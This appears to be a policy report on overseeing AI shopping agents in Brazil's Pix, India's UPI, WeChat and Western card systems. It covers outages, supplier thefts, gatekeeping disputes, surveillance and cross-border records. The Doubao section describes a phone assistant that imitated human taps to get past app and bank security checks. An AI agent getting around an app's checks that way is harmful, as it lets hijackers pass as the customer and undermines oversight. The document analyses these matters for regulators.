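On 5 September 2025, a week after the attack on Sinqia, the central bank imposed the R$15,000 limit on each Pix payment from institutions that connect through outside technology providers. Few shoppers would notice the limit, since 99 per cent of the payments the settlement system handled that December were below R$3,900. But a thief would now need more than 36,000 payments to steal as much as BMP lost.

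A computer could send that many in an hour, at about ten a second, so the limit works only if somebody notices the burst. In 2025 the central bank also built a tool that detects unusual movements in institutions' settlement accounts and alerts the institutions. The accounts cannot go below zero, which caps the loss at the money in them. But institutions often add money on Fridays to cover the weekend, and a thief could time an attack to when balances are high.

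An institution can escape the R$15,000 limit if its provider is accredited and an independent auditor confirms several safeguards. Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2025) lists them:

- The institution does not share with the provider the private keys that sign its Pix messages.
- It checks that nobody has altered a payment before it signs.
- It uses different digital certificates for testing and for real payments.
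- It uses separate certificates for signing messages and for connecting to Pix.

The rule on private keys matters most because if a provider can sign for a bank, anyone who takes over the provider can too. An overseer could similarly ask whether an AI company's own staff or systems could create a customer's approval.

In early 2026 the central bank made accreditation stricter. It can now demand more capital from a provider at any time, and providers must file annual reports and keep records that make activity traceable. The bank also gave providers eight months to adapt instead of four, but the R$15,000 limit stays in place until a provider completes accreditation, according to SB24Horas.

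That same week, attackers took money from a pooled account at Banco do Nordeste, and the bank suspended its Pix service. A pooled account holds many users' money without identifying each owner, which makes it harder to tell whose money was stolen. By July the central bank was considering restricting Pix access for institutions with weak cybersecurity, according to Jornal de Brasília's *BC estuda limitar acesso ao Pix a instituições mais vulneráveis* (2026).

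The central bank can impose such rules on every institution at once, but Pix also depends on the central bank's budget. Jornal de Brasília's *Cortes no orçamento do BC ameaçam segurança e inovação do Pix* (2026) reports that later that month, the bank's staff and outside experts warned that cuts were putting Pix's security at high risk. The staff have an interest in a larger budget, but if they are right, there is no rival operator that could take over Pix.

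### Failures in the Western mix

Western payment systems can also fail at a central point. On 1 June 2018 a faulty switch in one of Visa's European data centres disrupted card payments for about ten hours because the backup did not take over properly. About 5.2 million payments failed. Mastercard and cash machines still worked, so many people could pay another way. The following year the Bank of England ordered Visa to carry out the recommendations of an outside review.

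Competing payment companies sometimes share a hidden point of failure because they depend on the same supplier. On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's cloud computing business disrupted the payment app Venmo, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and several British banks. An outage at an AI company would likewise stop its agents from shopping through UPI, Pix and cards.

Thieves also break into Western companies through their suppliers. In 2013, thieves used credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor to get into the American retailer Target, and took about 40 million card numbers. The card networks had already planned to make shops without chip readers liable for more fraud starting in October 2015, and they kept to that date.

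| Failure | How far the damage spread | How fast the rules changed |
|---|---|---|
| **UPI overload, April 2025** | Across India; roughly 39 million failed attempts | New limits on status checks after 14 days |
| **C&M theft, June 2025** | At least six institutions robbed; Pix disrupted at almost 300 | R$15,000 limit after 67 days |
| **Visa in Europe, June 2018** | 5.2 million failed payments; other networks still worked | Order to Visa the following year |
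| **Amazon's cloud, October 2025** | Many companies in several countries | Amazon disabled the faulty automation within days; no common new rule for payment companies |
| **Target theft, 2013** | About 40 million cards | Chip-card deadline stayed at October 2015 |

These cases are too few and too different to compare precisely. Still, NPCI and Brazil's central bank needed only weeks to change the rules for thousands of apps, banks and suppliers, while no Western body could do the same for cards, bank transfers and cloud companies together. But the West's mix of systems is better at keeping payments going during a failure, because people are more likely to have a separate network to use.

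### Overseeing agents during an outage

A partial failure can be harder to oversee than a complete one. When only half of all payments go through, agents continue to spend, but confirmations arrive late or not at all. Thousands of properly working agents would retry their payments, setting off the alarm that detects agents placing orders twice. A customer might try to cancel an agent's permission and find that the app cannot reach the bank. The AI company could still switch off the agent, so customers need a stop button on its service as well.

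If the register of approved agents fails, the bank has to decide whether to accept agents it cannot check. Refusing them is safer, and delaying a household's groceries does little harm. The bank could still let agents pay for a few urgent things, such as medicine, up to a small limit. Websites that keep copies of Visa's directory of agents can still check signatures during an outage.

An agent with a card could also switch to it when UPI fails. This helps the household, but somebody has to add the card and UPI payments together afterwards, or the agent could spend its full allowance on each.

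A payment system and its fallback can also fail together. On 30 November 2026, people in Mysuru could neither pay by UPI nor withdraw cash for a time. Star of Mysore's *Server glitch hits UPI transactions* (2026) attributes this to a major server problem. NPCI also runs the switch that connects different banks' cash machines, so access to cash partly depends on NPCI too.

| Fallback in India | If the customer's bank fails | If NPCI's UPI switch fails | Can an agent use it? |
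|---|---|---|---|
| **UPI account at another bank** | Works | Fails | Yes, if the customer has linked it |
| **UPI Lite, a wallet for small payments** | Usually works | Mostly fails; an offline version needs two phones side by side | Not without the phone |
| **Visa or Mastercard card from another bank** | Works | Should work | Yes, if the customer has provided it |
| **Cash already in the house** | Works | Works | No |

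UPI Lite is useful because failures at a single bank are common enough to plan for. SBI's UPI service and banking app had intermittent problems on 6 September 2026, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *SBI Service Down* (2026). But NPCI is still a "single point of failure", according to Srikanth Lakshmanan of the consumer project Cashless Consumer, quoted in Angel One's *UPI Outages Explained*. NPCI passes the encrypted PIN to the customer's bank, which cannot approve an ordinary payment without it.

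Brazil plans to let people pay by Pix offline by holding a phone to a shop's reader, but an agent running in a distant data centre cannot use this method. On WeChat, messaging, shopping and payments can all fail at once. In March 2023, a cooling failure at a data centre in Guangzhou disrupted several WeChat functions, including payments. Alipay was the obvious alternative for customers who had an account.

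### A fire drill with agents

A supervisor could test all this before agents become common. NPCI or Brazil's central bank could set up a copy of its system with no real money in it, and invite several AI companies to connect 10,000 agents. The test could run as follows:

1. **Stop one bank's replies for ten minutes.** Count how often each agent checks or retries a payment. If the agents check every ten seconds, 10,000 of them will send 1,000 requests a second, and a million would send a hundred times as many.
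2. **Let some payments through but withhold the confirmations.** No agent should pay twice.
3. **Switch off the register of agents.** Banks should refuse the agents' payments or apply the small emergency limit.
4. **Cancel 100 agents' permissions during the outage.** None of those agents should be able to pay when the service returns.
5. **Suspend a supplier that connects many agents.** Measure how many honest customers lose service, and how quickly they can move to another supplier.
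6. **Restart everything.** The agents should return gradually instead of sending all their delayed orders in the same second.

A smaller test on the live system could follow at a quiet hour. Pix's settlement system handled about 1.1 million payments between 4 and 5 am on an average day in 2025, compared with 13.3 million between 6 and 7 pm.

Planned maintenance offers an even easier test. SBI announced that its UPI service would be down from 1:15 to 2 am on 19 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *SBI UPI services to remain unavailable for 45 minutes tomorrow* (2026). During the next such window, NPCI could count the status checks and repeated payments from each app to find out which companies' agents fail to wait.

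## Checking the power of whoever runs the system

When money was stolen through C&M Software, Brazil's central bank contained the theft by cutting the company off from Pix. Tencent can also cut companies off from WeChat, but it makes AI agents itself, so it may gain customers when a competitor's agent stops working. An outsider who sees only that Tencent blocked an agent can't tell whether the agent was dangerous or Tencent just didn't want it on WeChat.

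An operator's refusal to admit an agent is weaker evidence that the agent is dangerous when the operator has a motive to protect its own product. Suppose one in five agents seeking access is dangerous, and the operator refuses 90 per cent of those. If it also refuses 5 per cent of the safe agents, about 82 per cent of the agents it refuses are dangerous (0.18 ÷ 0.22). If it refuses half of the safe agents to protect its product, the figure drops to 31 per cent (0.18 ÷ 0.58). The operator stops just as many dangerous agents either way, so customers may not notice the difference.

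Operators can have other motives. A central bank may favour a payment system it built, and a government may use the system to watch or silence its critics.

### The Doubao phone

On 1 December 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released Doubao, a phone assistant that could use other companies' apps for the phone's owner. It came on the Nubia M153, a 3,499-yuan (about $495) phone made with the manufacturer ZTE. The first batch of about 30,000 sold out immediately. Caixin's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025) describes a demonstration in which Doubao compared prices across shopping apps and booked a restaurant.

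Doubao could do this without the apps' cooperation because it had an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which let it read the screen and send taps that an app would treat as coming from a finger. Phone makers normally reserve this permission for their own components, as Li, Lv and Zheng (2025) explain in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*.

Within days, owners who told Doubao to operate WeChat saw a warning about an abnormal login environment, and WeChat logged them out. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank asked customers to disable the assistant before continuing. WeChat denied taking deliberate action and suggested that Doubao had triggered its security controls. That explanation is plausible because the assistant's imitation of human taps also set off warnings in Taobao and Alipay, according to Singapore Polytechnic's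 *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025).

ByteDance soon switched off Doubao's ability to operate WeChat and limited what the assistant could do in financial apps and games. On 6 December it also said it would stop the phone from claiming rewards that apps offer to human users, Tech Edition (2025) reported. Even so, eight of 23 major apps restricted the phone, according to *当梁汝波带着豆包手机来“敲门”* (银杏科技, 2026), a self-published technology column. Taobao, Meituan, Alipay, Pinduoduo and the ticket seller Maoyan refused logins. WeChat, the map app Amap and the ticket seller Damai let people log in but kept the assistant out.

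### Security or rivalry?

ByteDance said that Doubao used its special permission only with the user's explicit consent and would not make payments or pass identity checks. It also said that it did not store screen content in the cloud or use it to train its models. Sacks (2026), in *China’s Agentic AI Controversy*, sets out a broader argument for such agents. If the data belong to the phone's owner, and the owner has told the agent to use them, perhaps the agent needs no further permission from each app.

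The banks had a strong reason to disagree, because they couldn't tell the agent's taps from the customer's, so a criminal who hijacked the agent would look like the customer. One user's video showed a bank balance from the phone appearing on other devices logged into the same Doubao account. WeChat messages also raise a consent problem, because a friend who writes to the phone's owner hasn't agreed to let Doubao read the conversation.

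In guidelines published on the day the phone launched, a Chinese standards committee sided with the app companies on one point, saying that agents must not get around an app's checks by imitating a user. It proposed "dual authorization", presumably by the user and the app, but acknowledged that a robust system would take time to build.

Tencent's chief, Pony Ma, called ByteDance's Doubao phone "extremely unsafe and irresponsible" at a company meeting in January 2026, according to Liang and Chen in *ByteDance reportedly eyes 2Q26 launch for new Doubao phone with dual-track partnerships*. He objected to recording people's screens and sending the recordings to the cloud. ByteDance's statement denied storing the images or training on them, but did not deny uploading them. Sacks cites an account in which the phone uploads an image of the screen at each step of a task that requires planning, and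 the server processes the image without keeping it, though customers can't check for themselves whether the images are kept.

There was also a commercial motive, since an assistant that compares prices across apps can take away the visits and advertising those apps depend on. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". Tencent had cited privacy in two earlier disputes with rivals. In 2017 it reported Huawei to regulators over a phone that suggested restaurants based on WeChat conversations, and in 2020 it blocked links from Alibaba's DingTalk and ByteDance's Feishu, according to Caixin.

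The banks' reaction is the best evidence that the security problem was real, because they had much less to lose from a rival shopping assistant than Tencent or Alibaba did. But Tencent could have been motivated by both security and competition, since either would lead it to block the phone. A better test of its motives is whether it would admit Doubao once ByteDance had fixed the security problem.

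### The second phone and the list of 151

ByteDance tried to negotiate, and TechNode's *ByteDance to launch second generation Doubao phone in Q2, sources say* (2026) reported in January that the company had obtained partial access from ride-hailing, food delivery and ticketing companies. The new phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale on 16 September with a protocol that lets developers allow or refuse screen automation and set different rules for particular pages and actions.

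For the first 30 days, Doubao would operate an outside app only if the app's developer had agreed. After that, it would treat a developer's silence as permission, with limits that depended on the app's risk. On launch day, a reporter for National Business Daily couldn't get the assistant to act inside WeChat, Xiaohongshu, Meituan or Taobao, although it could use ByteDance's own products.

By mid-October, 151 apps had rejected the Doubao phone, according to Yicai's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone*. Tencent accounted for 65, or 43 per cent, followed by Alibaba with 23, the video company Kuaishou with 14 and Meituan with 11. The other 38 included apps from two large banks, the three main telecoms companies and the AI developers DeepSeek and Kimi.

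Some of these refusals are easy to defend, because a bank has to prevent fraud and a game such as Tencent's Honor of Kings has to stop players from using bots. It is harder to see why a chatbot such as Tencent's Yuanbao would need the same protection. ByteDance's public list doesn't include reasons, so an outsider can't tell whether a refusal was for security or commercial reasons.

ByteDance could become a gatekeeper too. If Doubao became the usual way to shop by phone, it could send customers to the shop inside Douyin, ByteDance's video app. Sacks describes a proposal to prevent this by treating AI agents as gatekeepers under competition law. ByteDance's rule that silence counts as consent also puts the burden on small developers, who may not know they have to object.

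### WeChat admits some assistants and builds its own

In June 2026 Tencent began letting phone makers' assistants send messages and start calls in WeChat, according to *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent* (Chang, 2026). Months earlier, WeChat users had suspected Tencent of blocking Huawei's assistant from starting calls.

Tencent has a good safety argument for this arrangement, because it can log and limit commands that arrive through a declared connection. But sending a message is a much more limited task than comparing prices across rival shops, and the five phone brands Tencent was working with did not include Nubia, ByteDance's partner. Tencent seems willing to admit outside assistants as long as it decides what they can do.

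That same month Tencent began testing its own assistant, Xiaowei, with a small group of users. It planned a full public rollout for the third quarter, according to *WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026). It missed that target. Its third-quarter results, published on 18 November, still described a limited test that it was widening. *腾讯张军谈Q3财报* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reported that Xiaowei had 30 million daily users by then, the first figure Tencent had given. That equals about 2 per cent of WeChat's 1.45 billion monthly accounts. Tencent had not announced a full launch by early December.

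WorkBuddy, Tencent's desktop agent, had more than 10 million daily users. Tencent's new AI products lost 15.2 billion yuan in the third quarter, according to *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a commentary on the company's earnings call. Tencent therefore has a strong reason to want customers to choose its agents over ByteDance's.

Tencent also influences which shops its assistant, Xiaowei, uses. According to 钛媒体's *小微灰度的第130天*, an article labelled as AI-generated, businesses that build their own connection to WeChat's AI must score at least 80 on three measures and 60 on a fourth. Tencent has reportedly published those thresholds but not how it ranks the businesses that pass. If that is right and ten coffee shops qualify, a customer who asks Xiaowei for an iced Americano may never learn why it chose a particular shop.

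### India: two apps and a moving deadline

NPCI announced in November 2020 that no app should handle more than 30 per cent of UPI payments, measured over three months. It gave existing apps until the end of 2022 to comply, then extended the deadline to the end of 2024 and again to the end of 2026. PhonePe and Google Pay together handle 77 per cent of UPI payments. Both can meet the cap only if customers move at least 17 per cent of all UPI payments to other apps, or about 4.3 billion payments a month at the volume of October 2026.

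NPCI can stop an app above the cap from signing up new customers, but strict enforcement would inconvenience people who have freely chosen PhonePe or Google Pay. Smaller rivals have also struggled to pay for growth, because UPI apps can't charge shops the fee that card companies do. Each extension of the deadline may therefore have been reasonable, but after two of them, a large company has good reason to think it can outlast the rule.

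Meanwhile, NPCI limited how many people could use UPI through WhatsApp, which already had hundreds of millions of Indian users. It removed the last limit only on 31 December 2024. NPCI wanted to avoid a sudden rush of new users, but the limits also protected the two leading apps from a potential competitor.

AI agents give the leading apps a new conflict of interest. Google runs Google Pay, makes the Gemini assistant and developed AP2. Walmart controls both PhonePe and Flipkart, one of India's largest online shops. Either could make it easier to approve payments by its own agent than by a competitor's. The 30 per cent cap wouldn't prevent this, because it limits an app's size, not how it treats agents. Unlike WeChat users, though, UPI customers can install another app and still pay the same people.

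### Brazil: the rule-maker runs the system

One argument for having Brazil's central bank both run Pix and write its rules is that this aligns the rules with the public interest. The bank has no shareholders and no shopping assistant to promote. It made Pix free for individuals and required institutions with more than 500,000 active accounts to join, which a private operator could not have done. It also learns from running the system, and it could respond to the thefts of 2025 by rewriting its rules within weeks.

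The case against rests partly on what happened to WhatsApp in Brazil in 2020. WhatsApp launched payments there on 15 June, using Visa and Mastercard. Eight days later, the central bank told the two card networks to suspend the service while it assessed the risks, including those to competition. Pix was due to launch in November. WhatsApp could not offer transfers between people until May 2021 or payments to businesses until 2023.

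The central bank had reason to be careful, because WhatsApp was on most Brazilians' phones and could have dominated payments quickly. But the bank was judging a service that would compete with Pix, which it was about to launch. An AI company whose agent pays by card could face the same problem if the central bank wanted agents to use Pix.

Brazil's Senate approves the central bank's directors and questions its president, the Federal Court of Accounts can audit the bank, and companies can take it to court. But none of these bodies has to approve a new Pix service before launch, whereas in India the RBI must approve new NPCI services. The departments that regulate Pix and run its settlement system also answer to the same board. Brazil's competition authority, CADE, could provide a more independent view if the central bank had to consult it before refusing a whole class of agents.

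### Watching and blocking people

Operators can use the same records and blocks to control people that they use to restrain agents. In *We Chat, They Watch* (2020), researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab tested whether Tencent monitored private messages. They sent politically sensitive images and documents between accounts registered outside China, which WeChat doesn't censor. When they later sent the same files between accounts registered in China, WeChat blocked them immediately. WeChat normally needed time to recognise a new file before blocking it, so it must already have analysed these files in the foreign users' conversations. Tencent replied that international users' content was private.

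Tencent has also suspended people's accounts. In October 2022, a protester on Beijing's Sitong Bridge hung banners calling for Xi Jinping's removal. Many people who shared pictures of the banners on WeChat lost their accounts, and some posted apologies begging Tencent to restore them. Someone who loses a WeChat account can lose contacts, group chats and access to other services with it.

Governments can also misuse controls they run themselves. In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou turned the Covid health codes of 1,317 bank depositors red. Rural banks had frozen the depositors' savings, and some of the depositors planned to protest. People opened the codes through apps such as WeChat and Alipay, and a red code restricted where they could go. The city later punished five officials, but the red codes had already kept some depositors from protesting.

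Closer oversight of agents would create more revealing records. To find out whether Xiaowei bought the wrong oil, Tencent has to link what the user asked for with what the agent bought. Chinese law requires companies to help the security services, and an individual has little chance of challenging a demand for those records.

Brazil sets stricter limits. Police and prosecutors normally need a court order to see someone's bank records, including Pix payments. Tax authorities can obtain records without one, and the Supreme Court upheld that power in 2016. But requiring a court order doesn't protect the data if someone breaks into the system that carries the orders. In July 2025 intruders obtained data linked to the Pix keys of about 11 million people through Sisbajud, the system judges use to find and freeze money.

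In India, the officer in charge of a police station can demand documents without a court order. The Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right in 2017, so an intrusion must have a legal basis and be proportionate. But a customer may have to sue to enforce that right, and the government can exempt its agencies from much of the new data protection law.

Indian police investigating fraud have had banks freeze the entire accounts of shopkeepers who unknowingly received small UPI payments from suspects. In 2023 the Kerala High Court told banks to freeze only the amount the police had identified as suspicious. The same principle would suit AI agents. If an agent misbehaves, the police could have the bank block its allowance without freezing the household's salary and savings.

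Splitting payments among many companies doesn't stop a government from blocking them for political reasons. In February 2022, Canada's government used emergency powers to have banks freeze more than 200 accounts linked to a truckers' protest. A federal court ruled that the government had acted unreasonably in invoking those powers, but only in 2024, almost two years after the banks froze the money.

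### Western gatekeepers

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an American AI company, closely resembles the one over Doubao. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent that can log in with a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued in November 2025, arguing that the agent broke its terms and that Comet disguised itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity called Amazon a "bully" and defended users' right to choose their own AI tools, as Li and colleagues reported.

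In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep its AI agent out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. She found that the agent likely needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month.

Amazon has a commercial motive much like Tencent's. Its assistant, Rufus, buys from other companies' websites, so Amazon wants some of the same access that it denies to Perplexity. But Amazon had to make its case to a judge, who gave her reasons in public, and Perplexity could appeal. In the Doubao dispute, ByteDance said in September that it had asked Tencent why some players couldn't log in to Honor of Kings and had received no clear answer.

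Competition authorities moved faster in the case of WhatsApp. In October 2025 its owner, Meta, changed the terms for businesses to ban general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, from 15 January 2026. Meta's own assistant could stay. Meta said that outside chatbots put a heavy load on a service it had designed for businesses to talk to their customers. The authorities suspected that it was using a dominant messaging app to favour its own AI:

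- **Italy.** The competition authority ordered Meta in December 2025 to suspend the ban while it investigated.
- **Brazil.** CADE issued a similar order in January 2026, which Meta challenged in court.
- **European Union.** The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 and told Meta in February 2026 that it intended to impose interim measures.

In March 2026 Meta offered to admit competing chatbots in Europe for a year, for a fee, and made a similar offer in Brazil. The authorities obtained these offers before deciding whether Meta had broken the law. However, a per-message fee can keep a rival out almost as effectively as a ban, especially if the rival's chatbot is free to use, so an access rule has to cover the price too.

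### Access, reasons, appeals and audits

An open access rule states in advance what an agent must do to gain access. It might require the agent to identify itself, sign its requests and stop when the customer withdraws permission. An operator would then have to admit any agent that met the conditions, including a competitor's. China set a related precedent in September 2021, when its industry ministry told internet companies to stop blocking links to one another's services, and WeChat began to let users open more outside links.

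Under EU payment law, a bank may deny a licensed payment initiator access to a customer's account only for objective, evidence-backed reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access. The bank must normally tell the customer why and report the refusal to the regulator, which assesses the case. If Tencent had to do the same, it would have to explain what Doubao had done wrong and how to fix it, but could withhold details that would help an attacker.

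An appeal should go to someone other than the operator and have a deadline, because an AI company can lose most of its customers while it waits. ByteDance promises to respond within three working days when a developer refuses its assistant, so a deadline of a few weeks for admitting an agent seems practical. During the appeal, the operator could let the agent make small purchases if the customer confirms each one.

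| | WeChat | UPI | Pix | Western mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can an outside agent demand access?** | No; Tencent chooses | Not yet; the UAP has not launched | Only through a licensed initiator | Through a licensed initiator to bank accounts in the EU and UK; generally not to shops |
| **Must the operator explain a refusal?** | No published rule for agents | No published rule for agents | No published rule for agents | Yes, for EU banks that refuse a licensed initiator |
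| **Does someone else regulate the operator?** | Yes for payments; only partly for the rest of WeChat | Yes, the RBI | No, although different departments do the two jobs | Yes, but different bodies for banks, shops and AI companies |

India has the clearest separation between operator and regulator, but the public still got no explanation when the RBI held back the UAP. Brazil could keep Pix in the central bank and still get some of the benefit of separation by letting an outside panel hear appeals from companies the bank excludes.

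An outside auditor could test whether an operator favours its own agents. The auditor would take the technical files of 40 agents that had applied for access, remove the companies' names and ask independent security experts to decide which to admit. If the experts admitted most of the competitors' agents that the operator had refused, the operator would have to explain the difference.

The auditor could test Xiaowei's choice of shops in a similar way. It would set up ten test shops with the same products, prices and ratings, label one as Tencent's partner and ask Xiaowei for coffee 500 times. Between requests, it would shuffle the order of the shops and reassign the partner label at random. Without favouritism, the labelled shop should get about 50 orders, and rarely more than 65 by chance. If it got 100, Tencent would need to explain why.

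## Overseeing agents across borders

A Chinese regulator that wants to know why Xiaowei chose a particular coffee shop can question Tencent in China, but an Indian regulator asking the same about ChatGPT needs an answer from OpenAI in San Francisco. Although the payment may stay within India, the records of the customer's request and the agent's steps may be on a server in another country.

In other cases the payment itself goes abroad. An agent that a network has approved in one country may also try to shop in another, where nobody has checked it.

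### A foreign model on a domestic payment system

In the pilot that put UPI payments into ChatGPT, nearly everyone who handled the money was in India. Razorpay worked with Axis Bank and Airtel Payments Bank, and the grocer, Bigbasket, belongs to India's Tata group. The RBI can give orders to the banks, Razorpay and NPCI, so India can see and stop such a payment without foreign help, but only OpenAI can switch off a faulty version of the model.

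Getting the records is harder. India has required payment companies since 2018 to keep payment data in the country. According to the Reserve Bank of India's (RBI) *Storage of Payment System Data*, a company may process a payment abroad, but it must delete the foreign copy within one business day or 24 hours, whichever comes first, and then store the data only in India. The rule covers names, account details, PINs, amounts, times and reference numbers. It also applies to outside vendors that a payment company hires to help provide its services. Scroll.in's *Payments can be processed abroad but data should be stored in India* reports that the RBI wanted "unfettered access" to the data for supervision.

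This gives the RBI the record of a ₹640 payment to a grocer, but probably not the conversation about rice, oil and lentils that led to it, because that isn't part of the payment message. It is also unclear when an AI company counts as a vendor. If Razorpay hires OpenAI to help provide payments, the rule should cover the payment data OpenAI handles, but if a customer asks ChatGPT to shop, OpenAI is arguably working for the customer.

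A strict reading of the rule could make an audit harder. Suppose OpenAI deletes the amount and reference number from its logs after a day. It would then be hard to match the payment record in India to the conversation stored by OpenAI. OpenAI and Razorpay could avoid this by both keeping a random code that identifies the purchase but contains no payment details. The RBI could go further and allow Razorpay to connect only agents whose makers agree to hand over the customer's instruction and a record of the agent's steps when a customer disputes a purchase. The RBI wouldn't need any power over OpenAI to do this, because the requirement would apply to Razorpay.

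Without such a contract, Indian police can request American help under a treaty on criminal cases, but that process is slow and doesn't help a household that received the wrong cooking oil. Where the model runs matters more than who made it, because if an Indian company downloads a foreign model and runs it on servers in India, the logs stay in India.

Brazil's banks use an arrangement that is easier to oversee. Poddar's *Brazil banks turn WhatsApp chats into instant AI-Powered payments with Pix* describes how customers of Itaú, Nubank and PicPay send their bank a text, a voice message or a photo of a shop's payment code. The bank's AI prepares the Pix payment, the customer confirms it in the bank's app with a password or fingerprint, and a receipt appears in the chat. Meta, an American company, carries the messages, but the assistant belongs to a bank that Brazil's central bank supervises.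 Brazil can therefore ask the bank what the customer requested, even if the bank rents its model from a foreign company.

Meta could still end the service by changing WhatsApp's terms, as it did for general-purpose chatbots. Customers would lose the assistant but could keep paying in their bank's app. Investigators could ask Meta directly for its own records, because Brazil's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the authorities don't always have to use a treaty to get data from foreign technology companies. That power is more useful against Meta, which has an office in Brazil, than against a small AI developer without one.

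China requires a local company as well as local data. Under State Council regulations that took effect in May 2024, a foreign non-bank company that wants to offer cross-border payment services to users in China must set up a payment company there, unless the state makes an exception. The new company needs at least 100 million yuan in capital. It must keep its systems and their backups in China, and it can't outsource core work that affects the security of money or information. Central bank inspectors can question staff, copy files and seal systems at risk of tampering.

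The local-company rule gives China someone to question and fine, which a rule about data alone does not. But the rule applies to payment companies, so it doesn't guarantee access to the logs of a foreign agent that connects to one. It is also expensive for small foreign firms, which may stay out of China.

OpenAI's own wallet avoids most of these problems because it launched only in the United States. Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that it started on 13 November with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, at first only for US ChatGPT Pro subscribers with eligible US-issued cards. Customers review the items, the total and the card before approving each purchase. The fragmented stack spreads the evidence among several companies, but when the shop is American, they are all in the United States, and a US court could order each of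 them to produce its records.

### When the payment goes abroad

Shops in countries including Singapore, France and the United Arab Emirates accept UPI from Indian visitors, and Chinese tourists can use WeChat Pay or Alipay in many countries. A spending limit usually still applies abroad, because the customer's own bank or wallet checks it before releasing the money. However, a marker showing that an agent made the payment may be lost when the payment crosses the border.

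India avoids the problem on UPI Circle for now because the software that customers link to it is not allowed to pay anyone abroad. NPCI would have to deal with the problem before lifting that ban.

Project Nexus is one place where a marker could disappear. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, designed Nexus to connect national instant-payment systems. The BIS has since handed it to Nexus Global Payments, a company that Asian central banks set up in 2025. The company names India, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand as its founders and has since added Indonesia. The European Central Bank is studying whether it could connect too. Nexus doesn't carry customers' payments yet, and AlgeriaTech, a news site, reports that its target launch date is 2027.

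Suppose the Indian household's agent could use Nexus to order a birthday cake from a bakery in Singapore. In simplified form, the payment would work like this:

1. The household's bank gets an exchange rate through Nexus and checks the bakery's details.
2. The bank debits rupees, and UPI moves them to the Indian account of a currency provider.
3. Nexus converts the payment message into the form that Singapore's system expects.
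4. The currency provider pays the bakery in Singapore dollars from an account there.

The bank can apply the agent's limit in step 2, while the money is still in India, but the marker has to get through step 3. If the shared format has no field for it, or Singapore's system doesn't read the field, the bakery's bank will see an ordinary payment from India. If the shop were fake, Singapore could block its account but couldn't count how many agents the shop had deceived.

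Nexus makes this easier to fix than separate links would. Six countries connected in pairs would need 15 links and might have to agree on a marker 15 times. With Nexus, each country connects once, and one change to the common rules could cover all six. The best time to make that change is before the launch, when no bank has to replace a working system.

Alipay+, Ant International's cross-border payment network, already has a way to identify agents. According to its *Future-proofing wallets for agentic commerce*, Alipay+ registers and checks each agent on its own platform before the agent can use a wallet. The customer limits what the agent may buy, where and for how much, and Alipay+ enforces those limits on every payment. Each payment uses a one-time credential, so a thief can't reuse it.

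That protection is strongest inside Alipay+. The network connects more than 50 wallets and banking apps to 150 million merchants, but it reaches some of those merchants through national QR-code systems. The last part of such a payment goes through a domestic operator whose system may have no field for the agent's identity. To identify the agent, the operator would have to ask Ant International, headquartered in Singapore.

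India may soon face this question. PYMNTS's *Interoperability Now Drives Asia-Pacific’s Real-Time Payments Agenda* says Indian officials are reportedly discussing a link between UPI and Alipay+. The article presents the link as an alternative to Nexus, though India helped to found Nexus and could use both. India's storage rule is looser for cross-border payments, since it lets a company also keep a copy of the Indian part of the payment data abroad. Before agents use the link, the RBI should settle who keeps the record of each agent's identity and permission, and how quickly India can get it.

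Visa and Mastercard have an advantage in overseeing agents across borders. Each already connects a customer's bank to shops in other countries under one set of network rules, and the bank can enforce the same card limit in Mumbai and Madrid. If EMVCo adds its planned agent markers to card payments, both networks could carry them across most borders. UPI and Pix are less fragmented within a country than the Western mix of payment systems, but more fragmented across countries than either card network.

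| | Who can see the payment | Who can stop it | Who can get the agent's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT pays an Indian grocer over UPI** | India | India; the US could also act against OpenAI | The US; India if OpenAI cooperates or a contract requires it |
| **A Brazilian bank's assistant takes a Pix order in WhatsApp** | Brazil | Brazil | Brazil, from the bank |
| **A foreign agent pays a Chinese shop from a Chinese wallet** | China | China | The agent's home country; China gets what the payment company holds |
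| **An Indian customer's agent pays a Singapore shop through Nexus** | India and Singapore | India before the money leaves; Singapore at the shop's bank | The country where the AI company operates |
| **An agent pays abroad through Alipay+** | The wallet's country, the shop's country and Singapore | Any of the three, for its own part | Singapore for registration and limits; the AI company's country for the rest |
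| **ChatGPT Wallet pays an American shop** | The US | The US | The US |

### Competing standards

An agent that shops in several countries may have to register with several networks. UnionPay, China's card network, published a framework called the Agentic Payment Open Protocol in April 2026. UnionPay (2026) describes a test in Hong Kong in which a person asked an AI assistant for a taxi, received a list of vehicles and prices with a recommendation, and completed the booking.

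The framework covers registering agents, updating their details and removing them. It also records and checks what the user intended, lets users sign in once across several companies, and handles their consent to payments. UnionPay wants investigators to be able to reconstruct the whole process, which would help with a dispute like the one over the olive oil. So far it has announced a design and one successful booking, but it has not shown that an investigator in another country could get the records.

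Ant International, Mastercard and Visa began their joint "know your agent" project in September. According to Business Wire, they aim to link every agent to a verified operator, cardholder or organisation, agree on certification requirements, and monitor agents continuously. The companies will do some of this work in Singapore through BuildFin.ai, an industry platform that the country's central bank convenes. They have agreed to work together and "explore opportunities", but they have not announced a common register, a launch date or a duty to accept each other's approvals.

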